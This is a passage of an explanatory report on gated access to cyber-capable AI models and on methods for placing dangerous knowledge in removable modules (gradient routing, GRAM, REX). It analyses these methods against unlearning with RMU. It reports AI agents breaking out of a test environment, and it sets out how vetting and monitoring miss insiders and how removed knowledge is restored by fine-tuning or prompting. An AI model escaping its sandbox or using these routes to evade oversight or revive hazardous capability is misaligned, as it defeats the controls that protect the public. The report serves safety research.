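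In practice, the companies' policies are more alike than these arguments suggest. Before GPT-5.5-Cyber launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would go first to a select group and not to the general public. Hart (2026), in *OpenAI’s new security model is for ‘critical cyber defenders’ only*, compared this to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. In November, OpenAI likewise gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few Red customers first, planning to extend it to the rest within weeks. Google's Fairwind programme also lets vetted defenders use the company's leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the cybersecurity guardrails.

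All three companies therefore vet defenders before giving them looser access. How many people should get it, and how soon, is still in dispute. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, while Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after its expansion in June. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because one is a count of people and the other of organisations, and Daybreak includes the less permissive Blue tier.

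A narrow release works best for software that many people share. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a small hospital benefits as soon as it installs the update, even though nobody there has used the model. But the release doesn't help with a booking system that a local contractor wrote for the hospital, or with a badly configured network, because no member of the programme is likely to examine either. The hospital may also be slow to install updates. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw, so a fix can briefly increase the danger to anyone who hasn't installed it.

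Most of the early participants that the companies named were large, including Amazon, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia for Mythos Preview, and Palo Alto Networks and Cisco for GPT-6 Cyber. Starting with such organisations makes sense because a flaw in their products can affect millions of customers and they have the staff to handle a long list of findings. But the organisations left out may need the help most.

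International Business Times reports that OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and providers of essential services that have limited resources. A subsidy makes the models affordable, but these organisations still need someone who can apply for approval, set up the required security and judge whether a reported flaw is real. Paying a security firm that already has access might help a small water company more.

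### Control inside the customer's organisation

Critics of approval programmes can object that a developer who vets an organisation learns little about the individuals inside it who send the requests. A bank may pass every check and still have a dishonest employee, a manager who sets the wrong target or a shared computer that anyone can use.

The developers respond that they don't rely on vetting alone. They also monitor use, let customers limit access to particular projects and forbid resale. These measures differ in strength. Limiting access to one project prevents employees outside it from using the looser safeguards unless they obtain the project's credentials. The ban on resale relies on a promise from customers, backed by the threat of losing access. Monitoring may stop an attack under way, but only if the developer or its software recognises it in time.

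Much of the remaining protection is up to the customer. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in a sandbox, an environment isolated from sensitive systems and the open internet. It also tells them to specify which systems the model may access and to enforce those limits with permission settings. In Codex, it encourages them to use auto-review, which checks actions that need elevated permissions and can block those that risk serious damage. In August this was a recommendation backed by the app's default settings, so a customer in a hurry could still give the model full access, and the customers most likely to do so are also those who most need the protection.

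Even when the customer is honest, the model may stray beyond the agreed targets. OpenAI's training for GPT-6 Cyber included a simulation of a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as better at staying within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI tested this with a version of ExploitGym that included a honeypot, a vulnerable service outside the permitted scope that the model was supposed to leave alone. The test is sensible, but because the model was trained on a similar simulation, a good result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in unfamiliar situations. The training is also a behavioural safeguard rather than a gate, because a model that has learned to respect its instructions can still ignore them.

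OpenAI keeps some restrictions even on approved users, including limits on requests that could cause severe harm to critical infrastructure. A test with the industrial security firm Dragos suggests why. A Dragos executive quoted by Help Net Security said the firm put a leading model on a mock power plant network with almost no information. The model identified the machines that controlled the plant and found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment during a fault. A plant operator would want to know about these flaws, but few Red customers have reason to look for them in someone else's plant.

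### The price of monitoring

Monitoring is the developers' best way to deal with a dishonest insider, but it requires them to look at work that customers want to keep private. A security researcher's session may contain details of a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, as well as the methods the researcher uses to earn a living.

This led to a dispute in the autumn. Johnson reports that OpenAI told Blue users with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, including safeguards against misuse, even if they had chosen not to share it. Users were angry because they feared their work would train models that compete with their businesses. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, then said that they could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only for safety purposes. This is another promise to users, who can't easily check what OpenAI does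 with a session after they have sent it.

Anthropic has tried to reduce the conflict for its business customers. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, under which the company doesn't store what customers send. This should reassure customers with confidential data, but it could also make some misuse harder to find. An investigator who learns of an attack months later can reread the attacker's earlier requests only if the system kept them when it raised an alarm.

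### Misuse that nobody counts

Fully assessing an approval programme would require counting the attackers it kept out and the attackers it let in. A developer can count the applications it rejects, but it can't tell how many came from attackers and how many from honest researchers with poor paperwork. Counting the attackers it approved is even harder, because a careful attacker's sessions look like ordinary security testing and the victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

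A low number of known abuses could mean that vetting works or that monitoring misses many of them. A rising number is just as hard to interpret. International Business Times quotes OpenAI as saying it is seeing more attempts to use its models to cause harm. That increase might reflect more attackers, better detection or both.

An independent body could measure part of this directly by applying for access under false identities, with the developer's consent, and recording how many applications were approved. It could also have approved testers try forbidden tasks against dummy targets and record how long the monitoring takes to react. These results would be more informative than another exploit-writing score, although testers would still have to guess how much effort a real attacker would put into a false identity.

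## Can a dangerous capability be trained into a part that can be removed?

A dangerous capability can be trained into a removable part of a small model, at least when the capability is mainly knowledge of a subject. Researchers have trained language models that store much of their specialised virology knowledge in a separate module, and switching that module off leaves the rest of the model almost as good as before. They measured this by how well the models predict text, and their largest model had 5 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models have.

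In the approval programmes, the public models still have dangerous abilities, which filters and refusals are meant to block. If a developer put such an ability in a removable module, it could load the module only for approved users. An attacker who got past the public model's filter would then reach a model that lacked the ability.

Researchers developed the method in three papers, from 2024, December 2025 and July 2026. Alex Cloud is an author of all three, so they confirm each other less than papers from unrelated teams would.

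### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, a paragraph about viruses changes weights throughout the network. The training algorithm adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which is how much the error in predicting the next token would change if that weight changed slightly.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. The algorithm works backwards from the error through the network, and at each point v it adds up what comes back from every later point u that v feeds into:

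gradient at v = sum over u of [ α × (gradient at u) × (effect of v on u) ]

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If the developer sets α to 0 on certain connections whenever the text is about virology, no gradient from that text passes back through them. The model still uses those connections to make its prediction, so the mask affects only what the model learns.

Cloud and colleagues turned this into a method for removing knowledge. They added extra neurons (the network's computing units) to some layers, directed the learning from chosen text into them, and deleted them after training. They then repaired the damage from the deletion with a little fine-tuning on ordinary text. They tested the method on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. They tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up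 about a fifth of the total.

When every such story had a label, data filtering resisted later retraining best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. But the model also got worse at the other stories, and the more text the researchers routed, the worse it got.

Routing can remove even knowledge learned from stories that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues explain this by an effect they call absorption. The extra neurons learn about forests from the labelled stories. When the network trains on an unlabelled forest story, these neurons already help to predict it, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so those weights learn less about forests. With filtering, the whole network learns from every forest story the filter misses.

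They saw something similar when they routed the single word "California" to one number in a model's internal state. Words they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that number.

Their test on a dual-use subject was less clear-cut. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts text, by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion did at least as much general damage as targeted damage. The researchers then repaired the model with web text and tried to restore the virology with two documents. The final loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text. The lasting damage was therefore somewhat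 greater on virology, but training on two documents is a very weak attempt to restore the capability.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed where the mask applies. The 2024 version blocked the learning signal at the outputs of certain neurons. This also disturbed the learning of weights further back, and it still let text on the unwanted subject change some weights that stayed in the model after the deletion. The new method, selective gradient masking, calculates all the gradients as usual. If the text is labelled as being on the unwanted subject, it then sets the gradients of the general weights to zero before updating the model. On text labelled "ordinary", it switches the dedicated weights off so that the model learns to manage without them. Unlabelled text trains all the weights.

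Knowledge might still leak into the general weights. A commenter on the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* expected earlier layers to learn the same knowledge from the gradients that flow back through the designated weights.

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in a model with 64 million weights trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish. Leakage was higher in smaller models. Spanish is a fairly easy case, though, because much of its vocabulary does not occur in English, whereas a virology paper shares most of its words with other scientific papers.

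In a harder test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared masking with two filters, one that dropped biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. The masked model did about as well on general knowledge as an ordinary model trained with 5% less computing. Restoring its biology to normal took 350 steps of fine-tuning on about 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 50 steps after a standard unlearning method.

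These results describe the model after the deletion, but a gated model must also be useful to approved users, who keep the biology part. At first, the model with that part in place was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing. Masking had kept biology out of the general weights so strictly that the model barely learned the subject. When Shilov and colleagues relaxed the masking, this computing shortfall fell to 30%, and deleting the biology part still raised it to 88%, compared with about 95% for filtering. They describe this as an early finding.

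### GRAM, layer by layer

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method designed from the start for several capability profiles. Most of the team works at AE Studio, and Anthropic collaborated on the research.

Each layer of a standard language model contains a block of neurons that processes one token at a time. GRAM keeps this block as the core and places one small module beside it for each dual-use category. In the main experiment the core had 6,400 neurons per layer and each of the four modules had 640. If x is what comes into the layer, E₁ is the core and E₂ to E₅ are the modules, then the output is a sum:

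output = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x) + m₅E₅(x)

Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off, so a module that is off adds nothing. The core is always on. In GRAM, the text's label determines which modules take part in training and the operator chooses which take part in use, whereas a mixture of experts uses a router.

The table gives the rules for the main experiment. A batch is a group of texts that the model processes together. The shared weights are all the weights outside the modules, including the core.

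| Situation | What is active | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary text | The shared weights, plus one random module in about a fifth of the batches | Everything that is active |
| Training on dual-use text | The shared weights and the module for that category | The module every time; the shared weights in about half of the batches |
| Use | The shared weights and the modules in the user's capability profile | Nothing |

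The random module in the first row trains the core to work with a module on. Without it, the core predicts ordinary text noticeably worse when a module is on than when all of them are off.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report most of their results as a compute ratio. They train a baseline model normally on all the text and record its loss throughout training. Then they find how far into training the baseline was when it reached the same loss as the model they are testing.

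Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.00 on virology text. A GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 2.10, which the baseline had reached after 6,000 steps. The compute ratio is 6,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.6. The researchers find the matching step by fitting a curve to the baseline's loss, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of steps, and solving for the s that gives the GRAM model's loss. A model with a lower loss than the baseline's final loss gets a ratio above 1.

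The ideal ratio is 1 or more for a capability the user should have and 0 for a removed one. But even a model trained on no virology papers scores well above 0, because it learns grammar, general science and some biology from ordinary text.

In the example above, a ratio of 0.6 corresponds to a loss only 5% higher, because progress is fast early in training and slow later. The ratio is therefore not the share of its knowledge that the model has kept. It also doesn't show whether the model could help someone carry out a real task. Loss usually tracks performance on such tasks, but Roland and colleagues did not test whether a model gives worse laboratory advice with its virology module off.

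### The shared weights learn too

Anthropic's popular account of GRAM leaves out part of the second row of the table. In that account, only the virology module learns from virology text, while the general weights are frozen. In the experiment with 800 million weights, however, the shared weights learned from about half of the dual-use batches. In their own blog post on the paper, Roland and colleagues write, more accurately, that they sometimes freeze the general weights.

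Letting the shared weights learn from the special topics in a larger share of batches gives approved users a better capability, but also leaves more of it behind for everyone else. Roland and colleagues tested the whole range on children's stories. When the shared weights never learned from the special topics, the compute ratio was 0.88 for a topic whose module was on and 0.69 for a topic whose module was off. When they always did, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.89.

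Freezing the shared weights on all dual-use batches would therefore have locked the capability more securely but made it weaker, much as strict masking did for biology on Wikipedia. The researchers recommend letting the shared weights learn from 30% to 50% of those batches. A developer that feared misuse more than it valued the capability could choose a lower percentage.

### Sixteen profiles from one training run

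Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 capability profiles. A biosecurity laboratory could have access to virology only, a security firm could have access to cybersecurity only, and the public could have access to neither. A developer using data filtering would have to train 16 models to offer the same choice, and that number doubles with each new category. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* lists 16 kinds of dangerous knowledge, and covering every combination of them by filtering would take 65,536 training runs.

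The published comparisons cover six of the 16 profiles: all modules off, each module on by itself, and all four on together. The model had never trained with all four on, yet it did as well on virology that way as with only the virology module on. This suggests that combinations of two or three modules would work too.

Adding modules also did little harm, at least on children's stories. Roland and colleagues raised the number of special topics from 4 to 20 while keeping total training the same. The ratio stayed at about 0.9 for topics that were on, and rose somewhat, to at most about 0.74, for topics that were off.

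An operator can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As the number goes up, the capability improves steadily and general performance stays the same. A developer could in principle give a hospital more virology capability than the public gets but less than a vaccine laboratory gets, although it is hard to say what someone could do with a virology module that is only partly on.

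### Children's stories

In the simplest of the three main experiments, the researchers trained a model with 26 million weights on about 2 million short, computer-generated children's stories covering 48 topics. They chose four topics for modules, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, and treated the other 44 as ordinary text. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one with none of the four topics and four with only one of them each. They ran everything three times.

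In one test, the model continues a story about a boy called Samuel who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. Samuel finds a small glowing alien in his yard when the alien module is on. With the module off, the story is still fluent, but he finds tiny robots working in the fields instead.

The table shows average compute ratios. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 128 short samples from the removed topic to see how much came back. The unlearning method, MaxEnt, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the unwanted topics.

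| Method | Ordinary topics | Special topic left on | Special topic removed | Removed topic after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering give nearly identical results in every column, as the researchers hoped. The gap between 0.95 and 0.77 is modest, though, probably because simple stories on 44 topics teach a model most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens.

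The experiment also shows why GRAM needs a large core. The researchers tested an older design called DEMix, which gives every topic its own block and has no core that is always on. It scored only 0.25 on ordinary topics and 0.18 on special topics that were left on, because each small block had to learn basic language from its own few stories.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

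For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added four special categories, each with about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total: virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers and code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language. Lisp stood in for a specialised or private collection of code. The ordinary text included general scientific papers in the same format, so that a model could not look better at virology just by learning how papers are laid out.

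GRAM again performed nearly the same as filtering on ordinary text, on the categories kept, and on those removed. With its module fully on, virology reached a compute ratio of about 0.98. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five profiles, while GRAM needed one run with the same amount of computing as the baseline. However, GRAM adds weights to the model, as each module that is on adds about 10% to the blocks of neurons beside it.

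Switching off the virology module also raised the loss specifically on virology terms. In a sentence about how herpes simplex virus lies dormant, words such as "latency" and "viral" became harder for the model to predict, while the surrounding grammar stayed as easy as before.

This experiment is less informative about the report's running example, a model that can write exploits, than the category's name suggests. The cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on subjects such as cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. A model that predicts security papers badly may still be able to find a bug in a program, and nobody tested whether these models could.

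None of the models was an assistant, either. A developer turns a text predictor into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. The researchers do not know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. If a developer did this training with the virology module on, for instance, some of the knowledge meant to stay in the module might end up in the shared weights.

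### Training the knowledge back in

Roland and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was really gone by acting as an attacker would. For each removed category, they fine-tuned the model on 512 passages, about 0.5 million tokens in all, for up to 200 rounds. They then recorded the best result for an attacker at any point.

GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning undid most of what MaxEnt had achieved.

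The attacker in this test had few resources. Half a million tokens is roughly 1.3% of the text the module learned from. The researchers expect that someone with much more text or computing power could partly restore the capability, even in a filtered model. More text would not be hard to find, since the virology papers came from Europe PMC, an online library of biomedical research.

Someone who can only send requests to a model can't fine-tune it, but can paste a virology paper into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect models with removed knowledge to be vulnerable to this, as models trained on filtered data are. The attacker still has to find the right paper, and the model has to understand it without the background knowledge the removed module would have supplied.

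### When half the labels are missing

All these results assume that every document has a correct label. A real training set is too large for people to read, so a developer relies on classifiers that use little compute, and these miss some of the documents they should flag.

Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels on a model with 400 million weights by ignoring the labels on half of the text. The filtered model and the adapters handled unlabelled text as ordinary training data, so half of the virology text trained their shared weights. GRAM switched on all its modules for unlabelled text and updated all the weights. When all the modules were switched off after training, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed categories was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters.

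This is GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering. It is consistent with the absorption that Cloud and colleagues described. Shilov and colleagues had already found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish. Roland and colleagues consider absorption a likely explanation but say it still needs direct testing.

To get this result with GRAM, the researchers had to shrink each module from 10% of the size of the baseline's block to 1.25%, and make the core slightly smaller. GRAM's general performance was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the alternatives. On a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a loss worth 3% of the computing comes to several million. One commenter on the forum post predicted that leading developers would choose between routing and filtering mainly on differences like this in general performance.

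The missing labels in this test were also probably easier to handle than those in practice, because a document about viruses was as likely to lose its label as any other. A real classifier will tend to miss documents that look harmless, such as a veterinary manual with a useful page on growing a virus. Such a document may activate the virology module only weakly, which would leave more of its content in the shared weights. Roland and colleagues list errors of this sort as a question for future research.

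### Do simple adapters do as well?

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen model. Roland and colleagues trained a model on ordinary text only, then froze it and trained one adapter for each special category. They gave each adapter as many weights as a GRAM module and kept the total computing the same. When the labels were complete, the adapters closely matched GRAM at 800 million weights on ordinary text, on retained and removed categories, and after the fine-tuning attack.

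This should not be surprising, because the frozen model had never seen the dual-use text. It was a model trained on filtered data, so only the adapter could have learned the capability.

Performance fell in every category when all four adapters were active, but combining GRAM's modules did not reduce performance. Adapters also performed worse than GRAM when half the labels were missing.

The shape of the extra part seems to matter little. Roland and colleagues swapped the two designs in a model with 100 million weights, building GRAM's modules as adapters and the adapters as modules, and each training method still produced its own pattern of results. The results apparently depend on whether the extra part is trained alongside the rest of the model or afterwards.

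Adapters look like the more practical choice for a developer who has reliable labels and whose customers each need only one sensitive category. They require no change to the main training run except leaving some text out. The researchers warn that their test suited adapters, because 40 million tokens is not much to learn and the adapters were trained on them only briefly. A subject that takes billions of tokens to learn might not fit into an adapter.

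### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

In the last experiment, Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes: 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 million weights, then 2 billion and 5 billion. The amount of ordinary text grew with the model, from about 1 billion tokens to 99 billion, and the amount of dual-use text stayed at 1% of that. They tested one profile, with virology on and the other three categories off.

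GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering at every size. The compute ratio of the removed categories fell as the models grew, and the fine-tuning attack recovered less. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger one also learns what is specific to nuclear physics, which it can't pick up without the papers.

Part of the improvement in resistance to fine-tuning comes from the test's design. The attacker always had 0.5 million tokens, which was about a fifth of the module's training data for the smallest model but only about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker targeting a larger model would presumably collect more text.

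The evidence is also thinnest for the largest models, because the researchers trained each model three times up to 800 million weights but only once at 2 billion and 5 billion. At 5 billion, GRAM's virology score was higher than the trend predicted, which the researchers traced to their own training procedure. In the smaller models, updates from ordinary text diluted what the modules learned, so the researchers compensated by showing the models dual-use text three or four times as often. For the 5-billion model, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra text. They believe the right settings would have brought the score back in line with filtering, but they have not rerun the model to check.

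Nobody has published a test of GRAM on a model as large as the ones companies sell. Anthropic has not used it in any production Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect that building it into a commercial training process would take considerable work and add complexity that developers may not want.

The trend is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects they are supposed to have forgotten. An attacker cares about what a model can do, so a very large model with its virology module off could be more useful to them than a small model with the module on.

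## Can a removable part be added to a model that is already trained?

Researchers have added a removable part to trained models, but deleting it removed only some of the dangerous knowledge. A second treatment hid the rest, though further training can undo it. Shanghai AI Laboratory published the method, REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), in October 2026. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of it on three mixture-of-experts models with public weights.

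GRAM and selective gradient masking work only while a model is first learning a subject. In a trained model, the weights that handle ordinary biology already hold knowledge of virology, and keeping new virology text away from them doesn't remove it. The developer has to remove that knowledge, or make it unusable, without ruining the rest of the model.

### The WMDP test

Most research on this problem measures dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The published edition has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

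Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would help attackers, so the test covers closely related knowledge, such as laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

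Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs, though one with a high score may still be unable to use that knowledge. A low score is less reassuring for a model that can write exploits. The cybersecurity questions cover hacking tools, reading code and very simple exploits, and a good programmer could fail many of them and still work out how to attack a program.

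### Unlearning with RMU

Unlearning is the usual way to try to remove knowledge from a trained model. Li and colleagues also developed one of the best-known unlearning methods, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU).

As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, the model's internal state at that point. RMU picks one fairly early layer and trains the weights at and just before it to minimise this sum:

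loss = average over dangerous text of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × average over ordinary text of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the internal state at the chosen layer, and h₀ is the state the model had there before unlearning. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the state in that direction, and α sets how strongly to preserve the state on ordinary text. The later layers therefore receive a meaningless state when the text is about dangerous viruses, but nearly the same state as before when it is about cookery.

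RMU does much less damage than cruder methods such as gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict dangerous text badly. When Jin and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the model's WMDP biology score fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, but its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also fell from 82.4% to 28.1%, and it could no longer solve any of the school maths problems. RMU lowered the biology score to 44.1% and left the MMLU score at 82.4%.

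Early tests suggested that unlearning might also be hard to reverse. Li and colleagues tried to read the correct answers from the internal state of models treated with CUT, a forerunner of RMU, and did little better than chance. They also ran a program that searches for a prompt to make a model answer. It succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but had not succeeded on the treated model after 2,500. Neither attack changed the model's weights, however, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not stop someone who has the weights from teaching the model the knowledge again.

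### Why the knowledge comes back

An attacker may not need to teach the model anything dangerous to restore a removed capability. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used RMU to remove biology knowledge from a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Its score on biology questions fell from 69.6% to 13.6%. They then fine-tuned it on general web text, and the score returned to 69.5%. In most of their biology experiments, 100 training steps were enough for a full recovery.

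The score of 13.6% was already suspect, because a model that knew no biology but guessed every time would score about 25%. In this test the model had to write out its answer, and it often failed to give one. Doshi and Cooper Stickland raised the score to 37.6% just by putting five solved law questions before each biology question in the prompt. They concluded that RMU and a second method they tested install a filter and leave the information in the weights. By this account, unlearning is closer to a behavioural safeguard than to removal, although the safeguard is inside the model.

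Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. Acting as an attacker who knew some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, they fine-tuned models on those facts. They then tested the models on other supposedly removed facts that nobody could guess from the first set. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, which the fine-tuning could not have restored if the information had been gone.

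One explanation is that RMU leaves most of the knowledge intact but disrupts the model's access to it. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes RMU as filling the model's internal state with junk whenever the text is hazardous. Removing the junk restored much of the knowledge but not all of it, so RMU seems to do some deeper damage too.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that when harmless training text revives removed knowledge, similar sentence structure matters more than a related topic, which researchers had assumed was the main factor. Training an unlearned model on sentences built like the removed ones changes its weights in much the same direction as training on the removed text itself. A developer therefore can't prevent the knowledge from returning just by keeping biology out of later training.

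### How REX moves knowledge into new experts

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model is a separate set of weights, so a developer can add or delete experts. REX adds eight to every layer. Each layer of Qwen3.5 and of Intern-S2, the Shanghai laboratory's own model, already has 256 experts, and the router picks eight of them for each token. Google's Gemma 4 has 128 per layer and also uses eight at a time.

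The new experts start as copies of existing ones. Jin and colleagues count how often the router picks each expert for dangerous text and for ordinary text, and copy the eight with the largest difference. Suppose the router picks one expert for 32% of dangerous tokens and 30% of ordinary ones, and another for 15% and 3%. The second is the better choice, because the router picks the first almost as often for ordinary text as for dangerous text. REX then multiplies the original experts by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7, so that they compete less with their copies. Setting them to zero would have severely damaged the model's general abilities.

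Next, the model trains on both kinds of text under a rule adapted from selective gradient masking. Among the experts, dangerous text updates only the copies, and ordinary text updates only the originals. The copies are unavailable while the model processes ordinary text, so the originals must handle it without them. Because the originals are no longer trained on dangerous text, their knowledge of it should gradually fade. The router learns from both kinds of text, and the rest of the model, including the attention mechanism that relates tokens to each other, stays frozen.

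In four of the six experiments, including the one on Qwen3.5 and biology, Jin and colleagues set the copies' learning rate to zero, so the copies kept the knowledge they started with and the dangerous text trained only the router. "Relocating" is therefore a loose description here, because the copies preserved knowledge that the originals were supposed to lose.

Two penalties during training steer the router. One applies if the copies receive less than 75% of the router's weighting on dangerous text (65% for Gemma 4), or more than 2% on ordinary text. The other applies if a copy comes close to being one of the eight experts the router picks for an ordinary token. After training, the copies received between 65% and 76% of the weighting on biology text, compared with 17% to 27% before. On cybersecurity text, of which the researchers had much less, they received only 35% to 47%. Separation was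 also imperfect on ordinary text, where the copies' share reached 20% in the Intern-S2 biology experiment.

The developer then removes the copies and stores them. Some dangerous knowledge remains in the original experts and the frozen weights, so REX ends with a light round of RMU on the experts in a few early layers. The result is the public version, and the developer can put the copies back to make a version for approved users.

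### Scores with and without the copies

The table shows WMDP scores before any further training. The subject in each column is the one that REX tried to remove.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5, biology | Intern-S2, biology | Gemma 4, biology | Qwen3.5, cyber | Intern-S2, cyber | Gemma 4, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% | 57.6% | 58.9% | 50.8% |
| Copies cut out, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% | 43.2% | 45.1% | 48.1% |
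| Copies cut out, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% | 28.2% | 26.3% | 29.4% |
| Copies put back after cleanup | 80.8% | 61.9% | 71.0% | 46.5% | 52.8% | 38.9% |

Qwen3.5 scores 80.8% on biology with the copied experts and 32.4% without them. An approved virologist and a member of the public could use versions that differ only in these experts. The approved version of Intern-S2 is weaker at this stage, but 250 million tokens of further training raised its score to 78.6%. After that training, the approved versions scored 2.3 to 6.0 points below the original models, which had received the same training.

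The copies hold something specific to the dangerous subject. When Jin and colleagues deleted as many randomly chosen original experts as there were copies from Intern-S2 before the cleanup, its biology score fell only from 79.4% to an average of 78.9%. Deleting the copies lowered it to 64.3%.

However, the second row of the table casts doubt on Jin and colleagues' other inference from the 48-point difference on Qwen3.5, that the model stores the target knowledge in the copies. Qwen3.5 still scored 62.9% with the copies removed and no cleanup. On Gemma 4, removing the copies lowered the biology score by only 6 points before the cleanup, but by 37.4 points after it. The cleanup never touched the copies, so it must have changed how much the model depended on them.

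Perhaps the knowledge was in both the copies and the rest of the model, and RMU disabled it everywhere except in the copies. Or the copies may give dangerous text a way around the layers that RMU disrupted, so that the model can again use knowledge it had all along. Either way, the public version's low scores depend heavily on RMU, and later training tends to reverse this kind of treatment.

A comparison of different versions of REX supports the same conclusion. With selective gradient masking alone, Intern-S2 scored 68.4% on biology after the copies were removed. Adding the router penalties and making the copies unavailable on ordinary text lowered the score by only another 4 points, to 64.3%.

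### What happens to neighbouring subjects

General ability falls only a little in most of the experiments, but the losses are concentrated in subjects that many people need. After REX removed dangerous biology from Qwen3.5, the model's average fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, but only from 81.7% to 79.0% on all the other subjects. Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 lost about as much in biology and health, and further training restored only part of the loss. Removing cybersecurity similarly lowered Qwen3.5's score on the four computer science subjects from 81.8% to 58.5%.

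RMU alone did much less damage to the model's biology and health knowledge. When Jin and colleagues applied only this cleanup step to the original Intern-S2, its dangerous biology score fell to 33.3%, close to the 29.6% with the full method, REX. It still scored 85.8% on the ten biology and health subjects, compared with 68.2% with REX.

Jin and colleagues take this as a point in favour of REX. In their view, RMU only suppresses answers to the test and leaves the surrounding knowledge in place, whereas cutting out experts removes knowledge. That fits the evidence that RMU is shallow, but the result also suggests that the copies contain a good deal of ordinary biology. Withholding virology from the public this way lowers the model's score in medicine by a fifth, which is a large loss.

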